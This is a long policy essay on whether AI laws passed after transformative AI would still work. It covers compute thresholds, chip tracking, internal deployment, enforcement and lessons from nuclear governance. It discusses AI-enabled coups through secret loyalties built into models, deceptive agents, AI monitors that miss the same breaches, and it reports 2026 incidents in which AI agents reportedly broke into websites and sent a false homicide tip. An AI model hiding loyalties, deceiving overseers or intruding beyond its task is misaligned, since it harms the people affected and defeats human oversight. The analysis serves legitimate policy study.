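The EU's compute threshold is less rigid than critics suggest when they call hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a judgement quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Act requires the Commission to amend the number when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, however much compute it took, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In California, the Department of Technology only advises legislators on the law's scope, so a new threshold would presumably need a new bill (California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53*, 2025).

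### Why the estimates of efficiency gains differ

The published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied the first stage of training, pre-training, between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, which also employs Barnett. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. The post measures catch-up, meaning how fast others can match an ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier,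 where nobody has a stronger model to copy from, may be faster or slower.

Data are also scarce, because companies often don't disclose their training compute. A common method is to take one level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at the time, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this wherever it has at least three models. With so few points, one odd model can change the slope greatly. In the fuller version of MIRI's post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the yearly gain ranges from about twofold at one level of ability to nearly 30,000-fold at another. A weighted average is 57-fold, and the median is 16-fold.

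A commenter objected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, were driving the result. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought the method exaggerated, partly because newer models may be better prepared for the tests. The author does not fully trust the headline number either, and expects about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. When asked to forecast a single case, the commenter predicted a drop of roughly thirteenfold in a year, which the author also considered quite likely, so the two agree much more closely than the figures of three and sixty suggest.

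*Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that differences between companies can also bias the usual estimates. The estimates are too low if the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if those companies use the least.

For a law on successor systems, the cause of efficiency gains may matter more than their size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern model design's efficiency advantage over an older one grows with training compute. Epoch AI reports that the modern design is 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains work like this, companies became more efficient largely because their training runs grew, and a cap on training compute would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. However, the experiments stopped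 at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Some of the gains also come from better data, and those may continue without larger training runs.

Developers can also use a strong model to produce training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires an existing model, so a law that prevented the first transformative system would also prevent distilled imitations of it. Once the system exists, the fast catch-up rates apply to anyone who can get enough of its output. They are a much weaker guide to how quickly its owner could build something better.

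### Where the chips are

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15%, according to 2025 figures that Gomes cites. GPUs are the chips that most developers use to train AI. The two governments therefore have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of this capacity. Production is even more concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

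The remaining tenth still matters because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total that is. Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most chips are in American data centres. Smuggling adds to that number. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, roughly half the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

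American export controls are supposed to keep such chips from rivals, but the policy has been inconsistent. A January 2025 rule would have capped how much computing power companies could send to many countries, but the government withdrew it in May. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Gomes sees both episodes as signs that the government is willing to attach conditions to market access, though a condition that a company can meet by paying does nothing for safety. By June 2026, the Commerce Department was also applying export controls to models, in its order against Anthropic. Chip exports are among the few AI subjects on which the next Congress may pass a bill that Trump would sign.

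An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but officials also need to know where it is after export. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function, using a mechanism the owner can't switch off. In 2026 this was still a recommendation for the next generation of chips. He would also discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

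Neither export controls nor location tracking would stop an American company from training a successor in an American data centre, where the first one is most likely to appear. The government needs domestic law to do that. Export controls help indirectly, because a government that believes its rivals are well behind can slow its own companies with less fear of being overtaken.

### New chips and old ones

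Many of the AI chips already in data centres have no built-in monitoring, and they will stay in use for years whatever a law requires of new chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks governments should regulate new hardware anyway. The treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals and the end of leaded petrol both worked this way. Governments tolerated old products for years but held new production to a stricter standard.

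Gomes suggests starting with three rules for chips that can securely report on their own use:

- Every training run above a threshold set well below the frontier produces a signed record of the compute and hardware involved.
- A highly capable model runs only on approved installations, so that nobody can copy it freely.
- Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals and lose some of their functions if they fail to.

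Under these rules, officials learn that a training run has happened, but no run is prohibited. A ban would need that information, and a reporting law could use it. Gomes prefers these rules to restrictions on open models because he believes that people who are denied a model will get it, or a similar one, from a source that nobody monitors.

If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and no chip wore out, the chips that existed when the rules began would supply half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. The rules would then soon cover most of the hardware a company would want for an ambitious successor. But better algorithms also make the old chips more capable. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the old chips could, after three years, train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Gomes's approach should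 therefore work much better for controlling the next frontier model than for stopping someone from reproducing the last one.

The technology is also immature. Many of the secure environments that could produce such records run on ordinary processors, which are far slower than AI chips. Barnett says chip-monitoring methods have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering, because the plan depends on a few chipmakers agreeing to build in the mechanisms or on governments requiring them to.

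### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it, but most obligations in frontier AI law begin at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four American and European measures treat such a model. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only then. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let federal officials demand code and model weights from a developer, but it would prohibit only releasing a model without complying. Officials also can't ask about a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper think a company could violate the bill's requirements for years undetected, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

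It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). But Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most models in serious internal use, because one recital treats a model as marketed once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They also doubt that speeding up commercial AI development counts as the purely scientific research that the Act exempts. Even if they are right, the regulator would mainly see the company's general safety framework, since the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market.

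Internal models may deserve closer attention than public ones. Companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers, and some use versions that comply with any request. They may also let the model change code or start training runs, so a model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor. Whoever controlled a very capable internal model could also gain a great deal of power before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

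The state laws do contain one duty aimed at this, which is to submit quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. New York requires these summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. If a company in New York started using a model to build its successor on 2 January 2027 and finished in three months, the summary covering that period would be due on 30 April, about four weeks after the successor was complete.

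Kwon and Casper find other weaknesses. Both laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Officials receive the company's conclusions without the test results behind them, and nobody independent checks the conclusions or the results. The model may also change daily between reports, and the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

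The duty still gives officials a written statement of the developer's view of the risk, which they lacked before. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for certain misleading statements and up to $3 million for later violations. Its officials can also use a register, which California lacks, to see which companies to watch. New York lacks California's whistleblower protection, which makes it safer for some employees to contradict a summary they know to be wrong.

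A stronger law would impose its main duties when a company first uses a model for AI research. It could require the developer to test whether the model deceives its overseers, record who may use it and for what, and share the test results and the record with a small group of officials before the work begins. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give those officials time to object. Barnett would also consider resident inspectors. But it is hard to decide when testing a model ends and using it begins. A researcher who asks a new model to fix its own training code is doing both, and a law that treated every such request as deployment would stop a lot of harmless research.

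### When control of successors would hold

The easiest successor to control is the next large model from a company that regulators already know. The company's chips are in a few big data centres, and if the model still needs a large training run, the government has months to act. If the law required the company to report internal use and gave officials the right to inspect, they could influence that model even if the first one had taken them by surprise. The first model's weights would have to stay inside the company, because anyone else who obtained them could continue the work elsewhere.

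A government would also have to be willing to restrain its own companies. Barnett argues that almost any sustained restraint requires rivals to verify each other's compliance, and he doubts that world leaders would accept the necessary inspections today. But chips are concentrated enough that only a few parties are essential. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about nine-tenths of computing capacity, and the two could press other countries to join.

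Control is much weaker if the first system can produce its successor through many small improvements, on chips the company also uses to serve customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish this development work from customer service inside a running data centre. People may find ways to undermine that monitoring, and even the suspicion that a rival has done so could end an agreement. Barnett regards this failure as reversible, because states could switch their chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would lose every service those chips provide.

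Governments would lose control of low-cost imitations first. Once many people can match the first transformative system on a few old chips, no compute threshold will cover them all, and governments will have to rely on defences against misuse. The leading developers would still have the most compute, so rules on their largest models could remain useful.

All of this favours laws that take effect before the first system arrives, even if they are meant to control the second. For example, a tracking rule that applies to chips sold from 2028 won't help an inspector find chips a company bought in 2027.

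## Whether governments could still enforce the law

Rules on chips, successor systems and profits work only if companies obey the government. Some sceptics doubt that companies will do so once transformative AI exists, and if they are right, passing a law early would not preserve its value. This is the second main point on which sceptics and defenders of late laws disagree, after the control of successor systems.

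### What enforcement depends on

Suppose that in 2028 a developer hides a serious incident that New York's law required it to report. To punish the company, the state would need:

- knowledge of the incident, perhaps from an employee or a victim;
- officials who can judge whether it met the law's definition, whatever the company's engineers and lawyers say;
- a court whose judgment the company will obey;
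- enough revenue to pay the investigators and judges;
- rulers with a reason to enforce the law, which is stronger if they need the cooperation of the people it protects.

A state may fail to enforce the law because it lacks the knowledge, expertise, authority or money to do so, or because its rulers no longer need their citizens and choose not to. Sceptics usually have the first reason in mind, but the best-known arguments about AI and the state are mostly about the second.

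### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments give more and more work to AI, because those that keep people in the jobs fall behind their rivals.
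2. Taxes on wages shrink in importance, and the government lives increasingly off AI profits.
3. AI takes over much of policing, intelligence and defence, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and the state can stop protests more easily.
4. Politicians and judges rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, which ordinary people find harder to understand or use.
5. The government loses little by ignoring its citizens, while AI companies use their wealth to influence policy.
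6. People lose so much influence that they can't win it back.

This could happen without anyone plotting a takeover and without a sudden improvement in AI. Kulveit and colleagues use historical examples to link good government to states' dependence on their people. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

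The state in this account remains strong. Kulveit and colleagues think it might have less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenue than today's states. It would presumably still punish a company that lost control of a dangerous system, because such a system would threaten the government too. But it would have much less reason to enforce a law that protects job applicants or pays everyone a dividend.

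The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that nobody would interrupt people's loss of power to AI. That loss would take years, and for much of that time citizens would still have votes and people would still hold most of the jobs in the army and the courts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so companies that gain economic power can use it to weaken the political response. That makes a correction harder, but it doesn't show that every attempt would fail.

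Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of oil. Governments that depend on oil revenue often do worse than those of more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards, because they earn little by investing in people. Drago argues that AI that replaces workers would give governments and companies the same reason not to invest in people, with far more at stake. Because their revenue would come from AI, they would get no return on schools, salaries or welfare and would stop paying for them, leaving people unable to support themselves. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, extend the argument to political voice, which they think also depended on people's economic usefulness.

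The doubtful step in this argument is the assumption that governments will act on the incentive. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises research finding that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic and to have a weak bureaucracy. But there are exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A country that automates its economy under strong courts and a free press might also remain democratic. Norway's example is only partly reassuring, though, because oil never replaced its doctors, soldiers or judges, as transformative AI could.

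The comparison with oil also supports the sceptic's case less than it seems to. An oil state usually owns the oil or licenses its extraction, whereas AI profits go first to companies. A government can fund itself from those profits only if it can still tax the companies. A government that suffers the intelligence curse in this way can therefore still enforce tax law, though it may be using the money badly. If companies escaped taxation altogether, that would support the sceptic's claim that governments could not enforce the law, but the sceptic would need a separate argument about how companies would defy the courts.

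### When the enforcers are the lawbreakers

A coup would defeat the law more directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to take part.

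The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. A leader could then replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could also build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys, or a few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to build up power before seizing control. Each route would require far fewer willing people than an ordinary coup. If the plotters succeeded, a court could still rule against them, but the AI systems responsible for carrying out its orders would obey the plotters.

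The plan is most likely to fail when someone has to give AI systems control of enough force. Legislators vote on military budgets, and officers might object to handing their commands to systems that obey one person. Keeping that loyalty secret would avoid those objections, but only if auditors and rival suppliers failed to discover it. Exclusive access also looks hard to keep at present, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, though a company whose AI suddenly sped up its own research could gain a much longer lead.

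Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their best models. They want governments to supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These measures would help most if adopted before an army or ministry depends on one supplier.

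### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI takes over the jobs of people who could have refused an illegal order, its developers could design it to refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that an agent should serve its user loyally, but only within the law, and they call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman".

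Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because today's models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as their central innovation.

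Their example of an AI prison warden shows why existing law might not be enough. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his sight, and the warden fakes a doctor's note to stop the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the state may be immune, and the medical staff acted on a note they believed was real.

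Suing after the damage also works badly if a deceptive agent is hard to catch or its owner can't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive jobs and to reject any that score below a minimum. They are less sure what to require of private companies. One modest option is to make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents obey. Courts could also cancel orders that came from a henchman, and government agents could refuse to deal with other agents without proof that they follow the law.

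*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power. To prevent a coup, this rule would have to be in force before AI replaced the people who might refuse illegal orders. A head of state who already commanded a loyal AI army would have no reason to accept the test. Congress could start by requiring the test for AI agents that the government buys, perhaps in a defence bill. Because the executive branch does most of the buying, someone outside the president's control would need to run the tests.

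The frontier AI laws already passed do little about this danger. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That exclusion would not cover an illegal coup, but the law regulates developers and has no test for the AI agents that officials use.

The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents accepted them, a president who wanted to break the law could first reinterpret it, but if they didn't, software would be overruling an elected official. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict what a court would decide, with limits on what it may take into account. For example, the agent shouldn't treat an act as legal because the agent could bribe the judge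 or talk the president into a pardon. But some questions about presidential power never reach a court, and a single judge whose ruling changed the conduct of every government AI agent would come under enormous pressure.

Law-following agents could stop a general from seizing power illegally, but they would also obey bad laws, such as one passed by a legislature to remove protections for people the state no longer needed. The worry *Gradual Disempowerment* raises would therefore remain even if every agent worked as its designers intended.

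### Cheaper compliance and automated inspectors

AI could also make ordinary enforcement cheaper. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the state can spend much less on policing AI agents if they reliably follow the law. Suppose a country has a million agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the law on a given day. Investigators would face about 100 breaches a day. If developers reduced the chance to one in ten million, there would be about one breach every ten days, and a small team could investigate each one properly.

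Companies could use the same technology to prove that they comply. An AI agent could save test results and approvals as the work happened, track filing deadlines and warn staff when an event might count as a reportable incident. Complying would then cost less, and smaller companies might be able to meet duties that only large developers can afford now.

But AI also makes false paperwork easier to produce. A company that wanted to mislead a regulator could generate thousands of plausible pages, and officials who read only the summaries would learn very little. The law would have to require original records that a regulator's software could read and that were protected against later changes. It would also have to apply before an incident, since nobody can reconstruct a log that a company never kept.

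Regulators will probably need AI of their own to read those records. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, as systems become more capable, people will no longer be able to judge without help whether an AI's actions are acceptable. One of the most promising responses is to have trusted AI systems monitor untrusted ones. If two monitoring tools each miss one breach in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But if both tools came from the same model, the second might miss exactly the breaches the first did. A regulator therefore needs several suppliers, ideally including at least one it does not supervise, and enough money to pay them. The US testing centre's present budget would not pay for much of this.

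Automated inspection is still unreliable, as the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows. Outside researchers used AI to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, and warned that they could not rule out errors in that analysis. Representative Greg Casar raised this in a letter to Sam Altman, quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them only six days of supervised access. Better software would help reduce errors, but only a legal right of access would stop companies from choosing their own investigators and limiting what access they get.

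### How American authorities responded in 2026

The Hugging Face attack and later incidents were a small test of whether the authorities could enforce existing law against AI companies. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia authorities, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The table lists the main official steps.

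| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an investigation of AI companies | Consumer protection law |
| 24 August | Members of the House | Deadline for OpenAI to hand over incident logs | Congressional oversight |
| 9 September | Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Sent OpenAI 16 questions, due on 1 October | Congressional oversight |
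| 17 September | New York Attorney General | Asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct | Data security and anti-hacking laws, among others |
| 13 October | Justice Department | Created a task force, announced on 5 November | Existing criminal and civil law |
| 14 October | FTC | Sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Consumer protection law |
| 17 November | New York Attorney General | Announced an AI enforcement unit | Existing state laws, and the RAISE Act from January |

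The authorities relied heavily on OpenAI for information about the attack. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. House members received only some of the logs they wanted, a week late. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. A company spokesman responded to both senators by pointing to the detailed report OpenAI had already published, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

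Mother Jones regarded the Senate inquiry as a mild concession to growing opposition to the AI industry and doubted that OpenAI would comply. OpenAI was slow to answer a letter from House members, which supports some of that doubt. But replying slowly to a letter is very different from defying a court, and it is weak evidence that companies have escaped the law.

The FTC used stronger powers, issuing subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It requested marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of the incidents. This fits a consumer protection case, in which the agency can compare what a company promised with what it did. An anti-hacking case could be harder, because those laws generally require intent, and it is not clear whose intent counts when an agent does something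 nobody asked for. In the same week as the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, by Engadget's count. A few states have also sued, or are considering suing, over agents that intruded into other organisations' websites, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

That review of state enforcement, dated 27 November, describes investigations and lawsuits but no penalty for an agent's break-in. Four and a half months is too short to resolve most contested cases, so the lack of a fine doesn't show that the authorities failed. Their speed is more worrying, because about three months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the FTC's subpoenas. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds in three months. The Commerce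 Department acted much faster against Anthropic in June, but it did not have to prove what had happened inside a company.

Willingness to enforce AI laws was mixed. National Law Review (2026) reports that the Justice Department's task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases and recommend priorities, but will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January, and the department has already sued Colorado over that state's AI law. If the task force asks, the department's prosecutors should also notify it before they seek charges in AI cases, which may slow them down. The public seems keener. In a poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.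 Politicians who need their votes still have a reason to act, though Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to weaken.

New York's approach also relies on human cooperation. The Attorney General has asked for tips, giving employees a confidential way to report what their company has not disclosed. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* calls the request a significant escalation. This approach works only while companies employ people who know what is happening. If AI does most of the research, fewer employees will know, and the state will need inspectors or automatic records instead.

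From 1 January, developers must also tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws or wait for the Attorney General to act. Her new unit, apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI, was still hiring lawyers in late November.

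## What nuclear governance after 1945 shows

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous technology that governments regulated only after someone had built it. When the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, no law or treaty governed such weapons. Congress passed the first statute a year later, and the main treaty against the spread of the bomb took effect in 1970. These rules failed completely at some things but probably did a good deal for others, which suggests that rules can be useful even when they come late.

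### The attempt at international control in 1946

Some scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before the bomb was finished. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about it and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project so that talks on control could begin. Roosevelt came away mainly wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the years 1944 to 1951.

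In 1946, the United States worked on domestic and international nuclear rules at the same time. The domestic effort succeeded with the Atomic Energy Act, signed that August, which put the American programme under a civilian commission after a long fight in Congress over how much control the military should keep. The law came a year after the bomb, but the government already controlled the whole industry and could reorganise it.

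The international effort began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its report of March 1946, written largely by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations body own every uranium mine and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The body would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

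President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch changed it to call for swift and certain punishment that the Soviet Union could not veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. He presented it on 14 June as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

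Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. Each government was asking the other to give up its advantage first. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Neither superpower had paused its weapons programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

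### Why the attempt failed, and why anyone made it

Zaidi and Dafoe believe there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. The hardest problem was monitoring. Inspections thorough enough to assure the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have shown them what to attack. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway, and had been committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Many officials in Washington wanted the bomb to defend Europe after most American troops had gone home. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

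The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. But each government also had good reason to fear that the first steps of a deal would leave it exposed if the later steps never happened.

American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said twenty. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of the world's output. Truman believed Groves, whose critics could not see the secret information he relied on, but the Soviet Union needed only about four years. Outsiders have a similar difficulty today when they try to judge Anthropic's lead from a report with most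 of the strongest evidence removed.

Even so, it is remarkable that a country with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe trace this to four conditions:

- The public and many officials expected atomic bombs to destroy whole cities in the next major war.
- They had just lived through a terrible war and thought that ordinary politics had failed.
- Governments were already building new international institutions, such as the United Nations.
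- The scientists who had made the bomb campaigned for control and had great prestige.

Two of these have partial counterparts in AI. Many voters are worried, and some people who build the most capable systems are asking for restraint. But nobody has seen AI do anything comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima, and governments are letting old security agreements lapse instead of making new ones.

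Support for international control was also shallow. Some officials backed it to please the public or to keep atomic policy inside their own department, and abandoned it when the talks stalled. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his position repeatedly within a year and argued for control most strongly just before he retired. If an AI disaster produced similar support for regulation, that support might fade before legislators could draft bills from scratch, which is a good reason to follow Wiblin's advice and write them beforehand.

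The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan is weak evidence that the law came too late. When Baruch presented it, only the United States had the bomb, and even at the end of 1947 it had just 13. Governments had three more years to reach an agreement before the Soviet test, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a deal on terms the other could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. They think that would have required a much larger change, such as a more accommodating successor to Stalin or military equality between the superpowers.

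Some people at the time did believe there was a deadline. As one listener remembered it, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in a speech that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, because the two would certainly fight once both had it. That deadline passed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The war Russell predicted has not happened, though luck may have had a lot to do with that.

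### What the later rules achieved

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, it was too late for a treaty to prevent a second nuclear power. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had far less power than the body proposed in 1946. Signore Galilei argues in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The table lists the main partial measures that governments adopted.

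| Year | Measure | Years after the first bomb | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 12 | Created an agency to inspect civilian nuclear work |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 | Banned tests in the air, under water and in space |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 25 | Committed most countries to having no nuclear weapons |
| 1972 | SALT I | 27 | Set the first limits on American and Soviet arsenals |
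| 1987 | INF Treaty | 42 | Eliminated one category of American and Soviet missiles |
| 1991 | START I | 46 | Required large cuts in long-range weapons |
| 2010 | New START signed | 65 | Capped deployed long-range weapons, with inspections |

Under the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. France and China refused to sign. Countries have exploded more nuclear devices since the treaty than they had before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

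Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons have a better record. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time and nine have them now, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build them.

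Treaties did not stop the nuclear arms race, and they took a long time to reduce the arsenals it produced. The world's nuclear arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and peaked at roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after SALT I. By January 2026, it had fallen by more than 80%, to about 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The treaties were not the only cause, because the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, but they let each side confirm that the other was also cutting.

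Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on the outcome of this one history, since a single large shock could have changed it. A nuclear war in 1962 would have made the same late rules look useless. How governments behaved at each step is better evidence than the fact that the world survived.

### How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. More than 190 countries have joined. According to CSIS, no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and conducted its first nuclear test in 2006.

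But a country that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing. Critics therefore argue that the treaty mostly separated countries that wanted weapons from those that didn't, without changing anyone's plans. This is hard to settle statistically. A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

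The most careful of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that were similar in other ways, including how likely they were to join. It estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed the same, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would try within ten years. Governments that want a bomb have strong reason to hide it, so the comparison may have missed important differences between the two groups. CSIS reports that those differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

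Inspections gave the treaty a way to have an effect, but they sometimes failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, a member, had a complete weapon design and 36.3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. The agency responded by checking for hidden sites as well as declared ones, and in 1997 it approved a stricter inspection agreement that more than 130 countries have since agreed to. It still largely missed a Syrian nuclear site that Israel bombed in 2007. In Iran and North Korea, however, its inspectors revealed a good deal that other governments could act on. Those governments must enforce the treaty themselves, through sanctions or force, because it has no enforcement mechanism.

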